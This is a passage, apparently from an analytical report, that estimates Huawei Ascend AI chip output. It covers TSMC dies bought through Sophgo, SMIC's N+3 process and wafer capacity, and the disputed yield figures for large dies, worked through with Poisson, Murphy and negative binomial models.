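Here *d* is the diameter of the wafer in millimetres and *S* is the area of the die in square millimetres. The first part divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the wafer's round edge. A 300 mm wafer and a 665 mm² die give 106.3 − 25.8, or about 80 whole dies. The true number may differ by a few, because the formula ignores the die's exact proportions and the gaps left for the saw.

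At 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies need at least 36,250 wafers. TSMC could easily have made that many, since it shipped the equivalent of 12.9 million 300 mm wafers in 2024. The whole Sophgo order would have been about 0.3 percent of that total.

Dividing $500 million by 36,250 gives about $13,800 per wafer, but only if every die on every wafer was good. A customer who buys whole wafers pays for the bad dies too. With a lower yield, Sophgo would have needed more wafers for the same number of good dies, and the same $500 million would imply a lower price for each:

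> Price per wafer ≈ $13,800 × die yield

The 2.9 million figure seems to refer to good dies. Patel and colleagues say it is enough for 800,000 units of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C. At one die per 910B and two per 910C, those chips would use exactly 2.9 million dies, with no allowance for dies that fail.

TSMC doesn't publish prices for individual processes. Its 2024 revenue of $90.08 billion works out at about $7,000 per wafer shipped, but that average mixes cheap older processes with ones much more advanced than 7 nanometres. CSET estimated in 2020 that TSMC sold a 7-nanometre wafer for about $9,350. That figure comes from a cost model and is a few years older than Sophgo's orders, but it is specific to the 7-nanometre process.

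| Price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Dies on those wafers | Yield needed for 2.9 million good dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| $7,000 | 71,400 | 5.7 million | 51 percent |
| $9,350 | 53,500 | 4.3 million | 68 percent |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 3.3 million | 87 percent |
| $13,800 | 36,200 | 2.9 million | 100 percent |

At CSET's wafer price, $500 million would have bought 2.9 million good dies if the yield was about 68 percent. That is believable for a process TSMC had been running in volume since 2018, and well above the 20 to 40 percent that anonymous sources have given for SMIC. The share of fully working dies could be somewhat lower if Huawei accepted dies with a few defective cores. If wafers cost well over $13,800 each, $500 million could not have bought 2.9 million dies even if every die was good.

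The test is too imprecise to show which published count is right, because at the same price, 2 million good dies would mean a yield of 47 percent, which isn't absurd for such a large die.

The $500 million may not be an independent estimate either. It is exactly half of the $1 billion penalty in the Reuters report, and Patel and colleagues describe the fine as twice what TSMC made from the sales. They may have had separate information about the orders, but if they worked backwards from the penalty, $500 million is only a minimum, since Reuters's sources said "$1 billion or more". At CSET's price, $700 million would buy about 75,000 wafers, and a yield of 48 percent would then be enough to produce 2.9 million good dies.

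### How long the stock lasts

Huawei uses up its TSMC dies faster as it moves from the 910B to the two-die 910C. If it used all 2.9 million dies this way, it could assemble 1.45 million 910Cs before packaging losses.

In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected the stock to run out within nine months, or by early June 2026. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei uses it up in 2026. SemiAnalysis's shipment estimates can be used to check the date. It estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. If the rest of the 2025 units were 910Bs, that year's shipments contained about 1.46 million dies. The 2024 shipments contained between 0.5 million and 0.76 million, depending on how many were 910Cs.

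If all of these dies came from TSMC, Huawei would have used 2 to 2.2 million of them by the end of 2025, leaving 0.7 to 0.9 million. At the 2025 rate, those would last another six to eight months, until summer 2026. If one assembly in five failed during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes, the stock would have run out in the first quarter of 2026. If Huawei started with only 2 million dies, the CSIS lower bound, it would have run out by about the end of 2025 even without packaging losses.

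Dies from SMIC push back the date when the TSMC dies run out, possibly by a lot. In the same article, SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. That is nearly 2.5 million dies, far more than Huawei needed for the 805,000 units it was expected to ship. SemiAnalysis says Huawei didn't have enough memory to use them all. But if SMIC really made that many, Huawei could have left the TSMC dies unused, and the forecast that they would soon run out holds only if Huawei chose to use them first. It may well have, but SemiAnalysis gives no evidence that it did.

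Huawei's 910C installations in 2026 don't show that SMIC made the chips, because Huawei could have used TSMC dies it already had. The roughly 700 SuperPoDs Huawei added between September 2025 and September 2026 would have used about 540,000 dies. Based on SemiAnalysis's figures, Huawei could still have had more than a million TSMC dies at the start of that period.

### Claims that Huawei still reaches TSMC

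These estimates treat the TSMC dies as a fixed stock that stopped growing in October 2024. If Huawei found another intermediary, the stock would last longer and the 2.9 million figure would be too low.

In April 2025 Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis reported a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another company, but said they could not verify it. In September SemiAnalysis wrote that it believed Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make network switches and a data-centre processor on its more advanced 5-nanometre process. Neither claim has been publicly confirmed. The chips in the September claim are not Ascend dies, but having TSMC make them would leave SMIC more capacity for Ascend production.

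TSMC appears to have found other suspicious customers. Tom's Hardware reported that TSMC cut off PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation. The House committee wrote in August 2026 that TSMC had ended relationships with other firms over concerns similar to those about Sophgo. Nobody has published evidence that any of these companies obtained Ascend dies.

Under the January 2025 Foundry Rule, a chipmaker must presume that a chip made on a process of 14 or 16 nanometres or below is a restricted AI chip, unless an exception applies. The licence requirement behind this presumption first appeared in a different rule, which the Commerce Department said in May 2025 it would not enforce. The House committee feared that TSMC and its competitors might therefore conclude that they could ship unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China, although as far as it knew, they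 had all followed the Foundry Rule. In July 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited reporting that this loophole might be letting an unknown number of advanced chips reach China.

Until new US rules took effect on 19 November 2026, TSMC could check the computing power of certain Chinese designs itself and make those below the US limits. Now it has to treat advanced chips for the affected customers as restricted, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). TSMC has told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, two people familiar with the matter said. It also wants closer checks on customers' owners, packaging companies and shipping routes, including when an order comes through an intermediary in another country. Those checks would make it harder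 to repeat what Sophgo did.

A third source told Reuters that some Chinese AI chip designers had used TSMC's 7-nanometre process until the rules changed. Reuters could not verify the arrangements, and the source did not link them to Huawei. If the account is right, some AI chips from Huawei's Chinese competitors also contain recent TSMC dies. An estimate of what China can make by itself would have to exclude those dies too, but no one has published a count of them.

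## What SMIC can make: its process and its wafer capacity

Most of what outsiders know about SMIC's best manufacturing process comes from phone processors, because anyone can buy a Huawei phone. SMIC's newest generation, N+3, appeared in late 2025 in the Kirin 9030 family, used in Huawei's Mate 80 phones. Measurements of these chips help in estimating Ascend AI chip production because the process affects how many dies fit on a wafer and how much processing each wafer needs.

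### N+3 in the Kirin 9030

SMIC makes the Kirin 9030 on N+3, a denser version of its 7-nanometre process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) established this in December by measuring the chip's structure. Before the teardown, observers had variously expected a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. According to Reuters' *Huawei Smartphone Uses Chinese Kirin 9030 Chip* (2025), TechInsights found N+3 "substantially less scaled" than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes.

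TechInsights published more detailed analyses in 2026. *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (2026) covers the chip's structure and materials, and *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs how SMIC made it, including the full set of lithography masks. TechInsights sells those measurements, but the most detailed public figures come from the SemiAnalysis teardown by Ahmad and Wagner.

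| Feature | SMIC N+3 | Change from N+2 | TSMC N6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch of the lowest wiring layer (M0) | 32.5 nm | −19% | about 40 nm |
| Pitch of the next layer up (M1) | 38 nm | −9.5% | 57 nm |
| Pitch of the layer above that (M2) | 40 nm | −5% | about 40 nm |
| Gate pitch | 57 nm | −9.5% | 57 nm |
| Height of a standard logic cell | 228 nm | −9.5% | 240 nm |
| Transistors per mm² | 113.4 million | about +22% | 107.7 million |

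The density figures describe an ideal mixture of two standard cells, weighted 60 percent to a simple logic gate and 40 percent to a larger cell that stores one bit. They depend mostly on the gate pitch and the cell height. N+3 and N6 have the same gate pitch, but N6's cells are 5.3 percent taller, so multiplying N6's 107.7 million by 1.053 gives 113.4 million for N+3. The same arithmetic gives about 93 million for N+2, if its cells are otherwise alike.

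In transistor density, SMIC has roughly matched an improved version of TSMC's 7-nanometre process. TSMC's 5-nanometre process reaches about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. Epoch AI gives about 224 million for N3P, the TSMC process Nvidia uses for its Rubin processors, which is twice SMIC's density.

Density figures from different sources are often not comparable. Huawei gives 155 million transistors per mm² for the same generation of Kirin, 37 percent more than Ahmad and Wagner calculate. Comparing Huawei's figure with the 138 million for TSMC's 5-nanometre process would wrongly suggest that SMIC's process is denser.

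SMIC's N+3 process is 38 percent less dense overall than the densest cells of Intel's new 18A process, although its M0 pitch is tighter. N+3's M0 pitch is 32.5 nanometres, about 10 percent below the 36 nanometres in Intel's Panther Lake processors, which are made on 18A. Ahmad and Wagner put the pitch comparison in their headline and then called it cherry-picked. M0 wires only make connections inside a cell, and Intel has less need to pack the wires on the front of the chip tightly because it has moved the power wiring to the back.

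These measurements also affect estimates of how many dies fit on a wafer. The published figure of about 80 is based on a die of 665 mm², the size of the version TSMC made. N+2 needs about 16 percent more area per logic cell than TSMC's 7-nanometre class. If the whole die grew in proportion, it would cover about 770 mm² and only 68 would fit. The hardware site 3DTested suggests that SMIC's version is probably close to 700 mm², which would allow about 76. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the SMIC die's area.

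### Printing fine lines without EUV

TSMC and Intel print their finest layers with extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. Only the Dutch company ASML makes these, and export restrictions bar it from selling them to China. SMIC has to use the previous generation, deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which can print lines about 80 nanometres apart in a single exposure.

To get closer spacing, SMIC uses multiple patterning. It prints lines 80 nanometres apart, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the original lines. Each line leaves two walls of film behind, so the pattern repeats every 40 nanometres. Repeating the process on those walls halves the spacing again. Double patterning is just enough for N+3's M2 layer, which has a spacing of 40 nanometres, but the M0 layer, at 32.5 nanometres, needs quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner found supporting evidence in the M0 wires,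 whose widths alternate between 21.5 and 24 nanometres, as expected if the wires formed in different steps. SMIC appears to make the transistor fins the same way, by printing lines 128 nanometres apart and dividing the spacing by four.

Each additional step costs money and can introduce defects. The patterns also have to line up with each other. According to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*, the most accurate machines that ASML may sell to China align patterns to within 1.5 nanometres, while ASML's best machines achieve less than 1 nanometre.

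A fine pitch therefore proves that SMIC can make such a chip, but it doesn't show how often SMIC succeeds. The chip a lab removes from a phone Huawei sold has already passed its tests, so it would look much the same under the microscope whether SMIC had discarded one die in ten or nine in ten. The lab also can't see what SMIC paid for the wafer.

The Kirin 9030 shows some signs of strain, though none of them can be converted into a yield. The trenches for its M0 wires narrow towards the bottom more than those in the layers above. Two of its three types of processor core failed to hold their rated top speeds in tests. Its fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of that gap to Huawei's core designs.

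### The Kirin 9050 Pro

Huawei announced its next phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026. TechNode (2026) describes it as two layers of silicon with vertical connections between them, a design Huawei calls LogicFolding. According to *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test* (Li, 2026), Huawei claims 55 percent more transistors per unit of area at the same process node. By Huawei's account, the gain therefore comes from stacking, and SMIC has not moved to a finer process.

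Several analysts have opened Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that Kurnal Insights published photographs of its two dies on 30 September. Each die is about 121 mm². One does the computing and the other holds memory caches. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) describes the lower die as mostly cache and input-output circuits. *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* (Bùi) covers another teardown, by the reviewer Geekerwan.

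A user of the social network X concluded from the photographs that SMIC made the computing die on N+3 and the cache die on N+2. That is plausible, but photographs taken from above are weak evidence of which process was used. As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published cross-section measurements of the 9050 Pro like those for the 9030.

The new chip could still affect Ascend production because it uses about 241 mm² of silicon, compared with about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. Huawei does not plan to stack logic in an Ascend until 2030.

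### Whether N+3 is good enough for AI chips

In March 2026, TechInsights forecast that N+3's yield would be too low for data-centre AI chips, because of the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process. It thought China might continue for national pride even without commercial success. Three months earlier, its *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) had been more favourable, citing the process's "rapid maturity".

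Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the compute dies of the Ascend 950 on its N+3 process and will use the same process for the Ascend 960. It expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to use the next generation, N+4, which would be about 20 percent denser.

TechInsights extrapolated from a phone chip, and its March summary contains no yield figure. Epoch AI makes a claim about a particular AI chip but cites no teardown. N+3 is a reasonable guess because it is SMIC's best process in mass production. But SMIC has more practice with N+2, and Huawei might have chosen N+2 for a die that needs a good yield. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner still treated the use of N+3 experience in Ascends as a possibility.

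The 950's speed doesn't show whether it was made on N+2 or N+3. On Epoch AI's figures, a 950 has about half the computing power of an H100 from 800 mm² of logic silicon, and a 910C has about 0.8 of an H100's from 1,330 mm², so the two get almost the same computing power per square millimetre. A denser process should allow more, but Huawei also used some of the 950's area for hardware that makes the chip easier to program. A cross-section would give a clear answer, because the gate pitch is 57 nanometres on N+3 and 63 on N+2.

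The two positions are also closer than they look. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (May 2026) suggested that Chinese firms could reach "reasonable yields, large volumes, and commercial viability" by joining smaller dies with advanced packaging. Epoch AI thinks Huawei did roughly this when it replaced the 910C's dies with two of about 400 mm². A process that makes poor business sense can also still be useful to Huawei, which can't easily switch to another foundry. Cost matters less for an AI accelerator than for a phone chip, as heise points out.

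If Epoch AI is right, Ascend chips now compete with Huawei's best phone chips for SMIC's newest production lines. If the Ascend 950 instead uses N+2, they compete with older phone chips. The published capacity figures don't separate the two processes.

### How many wafers SMIC can start

The most widely used series comes from SemiAnalysis, which in September 2025 estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below. It called these numbers conservative:

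| Date | Wafer starts per month |
|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 45,000 |
| 2026 | 60,000 |
| 2027 | 80,000 |

The first value is close to the target of 50,000 that industry sources gave CSIS. SemiAnalysis doesn't say whether the later values are year-end rates. If they are, and capacity grew steadily, SMIC could start about 630,000 wafers during 2026. If 60,000 a month is the average for the year, the total would be 720,000.

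SemiAnalysis believes Huawei also owns and operates chip factories, some of them through shell companies. In autumn 2024 it estimated that Huawei would spend $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment that year, much of it for these factories. That was up from almost nothing in 2022 and would make Huawei the world's fourth-largest buyer. SemiAnalysis cited reporting that the factories' combined output could exceed SMIC's in 2026, but wrote in the same article that SMIC was still doing all of Huawei's high-volume production. 3DTested doubted that Huawei's own factory could yet make data-centre chips. Nobody appears to have published a count of working 7-nanometre wafers from these plants.

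Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, has also begun making 7-nanometre-class chips, according to unnamed sources cited by Reuters and relayed by heise. The sources expected several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. They said Huawei had helped and that Biren, a Chinese AI chip designer, planned to use the line. Even 5,000 wafers a month would add only about 8 percent to SemiAnalysis's 2026 figure for SMIC. Hua Hong would matter more in later years if it expands, especially since SMIC is licensing processes to it.

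### How outsiders estimate capacity

Analysts can't see wafers entering a factory, so they estimate capacity from buildings and equipment. Satellite images show when a company has built a factory and its cooling plant. The area of the cleanroom, the dust-free hall where chips are made, sets a rough limit on how many machines fit inside. The machines matter more, because a cleanroom can't produce chips without them.

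For lithography, the calculation is:

> Wafers per month = (machines × wafers exposed per hour × hours in use) ÷ exposures per wafer

In an example with invented round numbers, a factory has 20 machines that each expose 200 wafers an hour for 600 hours a month, or 2.4 million exposures in total. If each wafer needs 40 exposures, the factory can process 60,000 wafers a month. If a finer process needs 50, the same machines can process only 48,000. SMIC's calculated capacity could therefore fall as it moves production to N+3, unless it buys more equipment. An analyst would have to repeat the calculation for etching, deposition and every other kind of machine, because the kind that can process the fewest wafers limits the whole factory.

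Equipment makers' accounts show how much they sell to China, and SemiAnalysis found that several important suppliers get well over 40 percent of their revenue there. Customs records also show the type of machine, its value and where it came from. Neither source usually identifies the factory that received the equipment.

Knowing the factory may not be enough either. Companies can usually see new controls coming, and SMIC stockpiles equipment ahead of them, so a machine it bought in 2024 might not process a wafer until 2026. SemiAnalysis also notes that ASML is still allowed to sell its NXT:1980 lithography machines to China, even to some SMIC sites. A factory can use them to make older chips or, with multiple patterning, 7-nanometre ones.

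Sellers can also hide where a machine is going. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million for illegal exports to China. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026), the company sent ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon, to its South Korean subsidiary for assembly and then on to China without a licence. The 2021 and 2022 shipments were worth about $126 million, so Applied Materials, unlike Seagate and Bosch, paid the maximum penalty of twice their value. In its announcement, the bureau did not name the buyer, saying only that it was added to the Entity List in 2020. SMIC was added in December of that year, and press reports since 2023 have identified it as the customer.

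An analyst who tracked American exports to SMIC in those years would have missed these machines. Chinese customs data might have included them, but as imports from South Korea with no link to SMIC. The public learned the value of the shipments about four years later. It was less than 2 percent of the $7.3 billion that SemiAnalysis attributes to Huawei for 2024, and extra implanters raise a factory's capacity only if it was short of them. The case matters more as evidence that such routes existed, and outsiders can't be sure how many went undetected.

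SMIC's results provide only a general check. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, but that average covers every process the company runs, most of them much older than 7 nanometres. Gasgoo's *SMIC Q2 China Revenue Surges 22%!* (2026) gives the company's breakdown of revenue by use, which has five categories, none of them for AI processors. Consumer electronics accounts for 44 percent of revenue and smartphones for 17 percent.

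SMIC's statements about AI demand can mislead. *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates* (Ma, 2026) quotes its co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, on stronger than expected orders for "AI-related chips", but his examples were power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which go into AI servers alongside the processors.

### Who gets the wafers

Knowing SMIC's exact capacity would not be enough to work out how many Ascends it makes, because Huawei's phone chips and other companies' AI chips need the same lines. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the competition for those lines. SMIC doesn't publish how it divides capacity among these chips, so analysts assume a split.

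SemiAnalysis's baseline assumed at most 20,000 wafers a month for Ascend, a third of its 2026 capacity figure. SemiAnalysis wrote that this would produce "millions of Ascend die per month", which can't be right for the 910B die, because 20,000 wafers at 80 dies each hold only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones. At yields of 20 to 40 percent, the range anonymous sources have given, the output would be about 4 to 8 million good dies a year.

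Other forecasts imply much smaller shares. In a 2025 estimate reported by 3DTested, JP Morgan expected Huawei to get the equivalent of 600,000 to 650,000 dies of 700 mm² from Chinese factories in 2025 and 800,000 to 850,000 in 2026. For Cambricon, a Chinese competitor of Huawei in AI chips, it forecast 25,000 to 30,000 in 2025 and 300,000 to 350,000 in 2026. The table converts the main forecasts into wafers at both yields.

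| Forecast | Good dies in the year | Wafers a month at 40 percent yield | Wafers a month at 20 percent yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend, 2025 (SemiAnalysis) | just under 2.5 million | 6,500 | 13,000 |
| Huawei, 2025 (JP Morgan) | about 625,000 | 1,700 | 3,400 |
| Huawei, 2026 (JP Morgan) | about 825,000 | 2,300 | 4,500 |
| Cambricon, 2026 (JP Morgan) | about 325,000 | 900 | 1,800 |

The two forecasts for 2025 differ by a factor of four, but both fit easily within 45,000 wafers a month, so the capacity figure can't show which is better. JP Morgan also forecasts that Cambricon's share of the two companies' dies will rise from about 4 percent to 28 percent in one year. If it does, an analyst who carried the 2025 split forward would greatly underestimate Cambricon's share.

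Phones are probably the largest competing use of SMIC's wafers. SemiAnalysis points out that small dies are a better business for SMIC while yields are poor, because defects spoil a smaller share of them. About 450 dies the size of the Kirin 9030 fit on a wafer. If 70 percent of them work, a figure Epoch AI uses as an illustration, SMIC needs about 2,700 wafers a month to supply 10 million phones a year. The Kirin 9050 Pro, which has two dies, would need about 4,500 for the same number of phones, even if none failed when SMIC or its partners joined the dies. The increase alone is comparable to the number of wafers needed for all the Huawei AI dies in JP Morgan's 2025 forecast, at a 40 percent yield, although Huawei has so far kept the new chip for its most expensive models.

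SemiAnalysis argued in 2025 that Huawei had no strategic reason to use SMIC's lines for phones, since other Chinese phone makers could still buy from TSMC. If Huawei made fewer phone chips, it could make more Ascend chips without a new factory. The launch of a phone chip that uses more silicon suggests Huawei has chosen not to cut back.

Sources disagree on whether more wafers would mean more Ascends. Liang and Li regard SMIC's capacity as the immediate obstacle to replacing Nvidia in China, while SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI think Huawei will run short of memory first. Both could be true if wafers limit small designers and Huawei lacks memory. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit when it forecasts what Huawei can make with Chinese memory, and it acknowledges that these forecasts become upper bounds if logic dies or packaging run short first.

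## Estimating SMIC's yield on large AI dies

Anonymous sources and bank analysts have put SMIC's yield on Huawei's AI chips at anywhere from 20 to 50 percent. Neither company publishes the figure. Some of these sources clearly disagree, but part of the spread could come from people using "yield" to mean different things.

### What "yield" can mean

Suppose a factory starts 1,000 wafers, each with room for 80 large dies. Some wafers break or go through a faulty machine, and 950 reach the end of the line. The factory tests the 76,000 dies on them and finds that 15,200 work fully and another 15,200 work with a few faulty cores switched off. A packaging company joins the fully working dies in pairs to make 7,600 processors, and 5,700 of them pass their final tests.

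| What is divided by what | Result |
|---|---|
| Finished wafers ÷ wafers started (line yield) | 95 percent |
| Fully working dies ÷ dies tested (die yield, strict) | 20 percent |
| All saleable dies ÷ dies tested (die yield, loose) | 40 percent |
| Working processors ÷ processors assembled (packaging yield) | 75 percent |
| Working processors ÷ the most that 1,000 wafers could have supplied | 14 percent |

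All five percentages would be true of the same factory in the same month, and a journalist could call any of them "the yield". The 20 and 75 percent figures match what CSIS reported for the 910B die and the 910C package, respectively. The rest of the example is invented.

Press reports differ in which chips they count toward yield. *Huawei aims to mass-produce newest AI chip in early 2025* (Potkin, Reuters, November 2024) counts only chips that come off the line fully functional. TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production* counts "usable" chips, which could include dies with some cores switched off.

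Production estimates mostly use die yield and packaging yield and ignore line yield, so those based on wafer starts overstate output slightly, by about 5 percent in this example.

### How yield falls as dies get larger

Dust, scratches and badly aligned patterns cause defects. The simplest model assumes that defects land on the wafer at random, independently of each other, at an average density of *D* per square centimetre. A die of *A* square centimetres then has *A* × *D* defects on average.

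To find the chance that it has none, imagine dividing the die into *n* squares so tiny that each holds one defect at most. The chance that a given square has a defect is *A* × *D* ÷ *n*, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − *A* × *D* ÷ *n*) multiplied by itself *n* times. As the squares shrink and *n* grows, that product approaches an exponential:

> Die yield = exp(−A × D)

Under the Poisson model, doubling a die's area squares its yield, so a factory that gets 70 percent on one die would get 49 percent on a die twice as large.

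Epoch AI applies this rule to the Kirin 9020, a Huawei phone chip of 137 mm², or 1.37 cm². It assumes for the sake of illustration that 70 percent of these dies work, which gives the defect density:

> D = −ln(0.70) ÷ 1.37 = 0.26 defects per cm²

At that density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of 12 percent. The same formula gives 35 percent for a 400 mm² die, about the size Epoch AI estimates for the Ascend 950, and 18 percent for the 665 mm² die in the 910B and 910C.

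Real defects tend to cluster. One scratch can put ten defects on a single die and leave its neighbours clean, so for the same average number of defects, more dies have none. Two common formulas allow for this. Murphy's model assumes that the defect density varies from place to place, and averages the Poisson yield over that variation:

> Murphy yield = ((1 − exp(−A × D)) ÷ (A × D))²

The negative binomial model lets the analyst choose the amount of clustering through a number, α. A small α means strong clustering, and a very large α gives the Poisson result again:

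> Negative binomial yield = (1 + A × D ÷ α)^(−α)

The table starts each model from the same assumption, a 70 percent yield on the phone chip.

| Die area | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 137 mm² (Kirin 9020) | 70 percent | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950) | 35 percent | 38 percent | 41 percent |
| 665 mm² (910B and 910C) | 18 percent | 22 percent | 26 percent |
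| 800 mm² | 12 percent | 17 percent | 22 percent |

The choice of yield model matters more the further an analyst extrapolates from a phone chip. The models roughly agree on the 950's die, but for the 910B's die, the version that assumes the most defect clustering gives almost one and a half times the Poisson yield.

The estimate depends even more on the assumed phone-chip yield. CSIS puts SMIC's yield on the processors for Huawei's Mate phones at 50 to 70 percent, so Epoch AI's assumption of 70 percent is at the top of that range. If the yield were actually 50 percent for a chip of the same size, the defect density would be 0.51 per cm² and the Poisson yield on the 910B's die would be only about 3 percent.

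CSIS also gives two figures for TSMC's 7-nanometre process that allow a check on the Poisson rule. About 41.5 percent of Nvidia's GPU dies had no defects in 2020, and more than 90 percent of Apple's A12 phone processors worked. Nvidia's die, presumably the one in the A100, measures 826 mm², which implies 0.11 defects per cm². At that defect density, the rule predicts a yield of just over 91 percent for the A12, which measures about 83 mm². This is a good match, given that the dies differ tenfold in area. But companies guard yield data closely, and a figure as precise as 41.5 percent may have been calculated with a similar formula, in which case the match would be only weak evidence for the rule.

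### Dies with faulty cores

These formulas give the share of dies with no defects, but chipmakers can also sell many defective ones. Much of an AI processor is copies of the same core, so a designer can include a few more than the product needs and switch off any that fail. Nvidia does this by blowing electrical fuses on the finished chip, according to CSIS. A defect then usually reduces performance or disables a redundant part, while the rest of the chip still works.

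Spare cores can greatly increase the share of usable dies. At 0.26 defects per cm², the 910B's die has 1.73 defects on average. Suppose that half its area is identical cores, and that Huawei can sell the die if no more than two of them are bad. The other half has no spares, so it must have no defects, which has a 42 percent chance. The chance of at most two defects among the cores is 94 percent. Multiplying the two gives a usable share of 40 percent, compared with 18 percent if the whole die had to be free of defects. With one spare core, the usable share would be 33 percent.

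The split of the die's area is invented, but the result is close to the gap between the 20 percent yield in the CSIS study and the 40 percent in the Financial Times. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources were counting degraded dies, which could plausibly explain a gap of this size.

The right yield figure for a production estimate depends on what Huawei can sell. In March 2025 CSIS wrote that customers had little interest in degraded Ascend chips. Shan and Patel describe many versions of the 950 with different numbers of cores, which suggests that Huawei now sells more degraded chips. An analyst who counts degraded dies should also assume that the resulting processors have less computing power.

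### The published figures and where they came from

Chosun Biz, a Korean business daily, published an early report of a 20 percent yield for the 910B in mid-2024. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields* warned that translation software disagreed on whether four out of five chips were defective or only contained defects, which would leave many of them saleable. Tom's Hardware thought a total yield of 20 percent would make production financially unreasonable, so it guessed that 20 percent of the chips were perfect and that Huawei could use many of the rest.

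It also believed the die was only slightly larger than 456 mm². A 20 percent yield at that size implies 0.35 defects per cm². At CSIS's figure of 665 mm², the same yield implies 0.24, which makes the claim less surprising.

Asia Financial's *Four of Five Huawei AI Chips Defective as US Sanctions Bite* credited the same figure to TrendForce, a market research firm that also runs a news service summarising other outlets' reports. Asia Financial was probably repeating Chosun Biz's figure from that service, although the credit makes it look like an analyst's estimate.

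In November 2024 Potkin reported a yield of about 20 percent for the 910C, from one source who knew the results, and about 50 percent for the 910B. The difference is strange because the 910C contains two 910B dies. Packaging the dies without testing them could produce both numbers. If half the dies work, both dies in a pair will be good 25 percent of the time, and a packaging yield of 80 percent would reduce that to 20 percent. But manufacturers normally test dies first to avoid wasting expensive memory on bad ones. The 910C was also still at the sample stage, so its yield may have reflected early trouble with packaging. Or the 50 percent could include dies with some cores switched off.

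The 40 percent figure comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report. Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C Chip Reportedly Achieves Yield Rates Equal To NVIDIA H100* quotes the passage, in which two people with knowledge of the matter put the yield of Huawei's "latest AI chips" at close to 40 percent, up from 20 percent about a year earlier. Other reports, including Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*, applied the figure specifically to the 910C.

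The earlier 20 percent can't describe mass production of the 910C, because Huawei made none in 2024, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025), which summarises the same newspaper report. The figure must refer to either trial chips or the 910B. If it refers to the 910B, it agrees with Chosun Biz, but Potkin's figure can then be right only if yield rose from 20 to 50 percent within the year.

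CSIS published its own yield estimate of 20 percent in March 2025. A single source told it that about 16 of the 80 dies on a wafer were fully functional. CSIS is unusually clear about what it counted, separating fully functional dies from those that work at reduced performance and those that don't work at all.

Two banks have suggested a yield of 30 percent. Saleem, in *Mizuho*, quotes a 2025 note about Nvidia in which the bank's analyst Vijay Rakesh called SMIC's yields "fairly low", at about 30 percent. Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%* relays part of a Morgan Stanley report, posted by a social media user, that forecast 30 percent by the end of 2025. Neither quoted passage explains how the analyst reached the number. Both figures are midway between the 20 and 40 percent that the press had already reported, so they may be compromises between those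 reports rather than new evidence.

The reported yield for Cambricon's chips is also 20 percent. The figure comes from a Bloomberg report, which TrendForce's *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (2025) dates to December 2025. TechRadar applies it to Cambricon's Siyuan 590 and 690 processors. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* likewise describes SMIC's low yields as a threat to Cambricon's plans.

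| Date | Product | Yield | First known source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | 910B | 20 percent | Chosun Biz, relayed by Tom's Hardware |
| November 2024 | 910C | about 20 percent | One anonymous source (Potkin) |
| November 2024 | 910B | about 50 percent | Anonymous sources (Potkin) |
| February 2025 | "Latest AI chips" | close to 40 percent | Two anonymous people, Financial Times |
| March 2025 | 910B die | about 20 percent | One anonymous source (CSIS) |
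| 2025 | Ascend 910 series | about 30 percent | Mizuho estimate (Saleem) |
| End of 2025 | SMIC's AI chips | 30 percent | Morgan Stanley forecast (Wccftech) |
| December 2025 | Cambricon 590 and 690 | 20 percent | Bloomberg, relayed by TechRadar |

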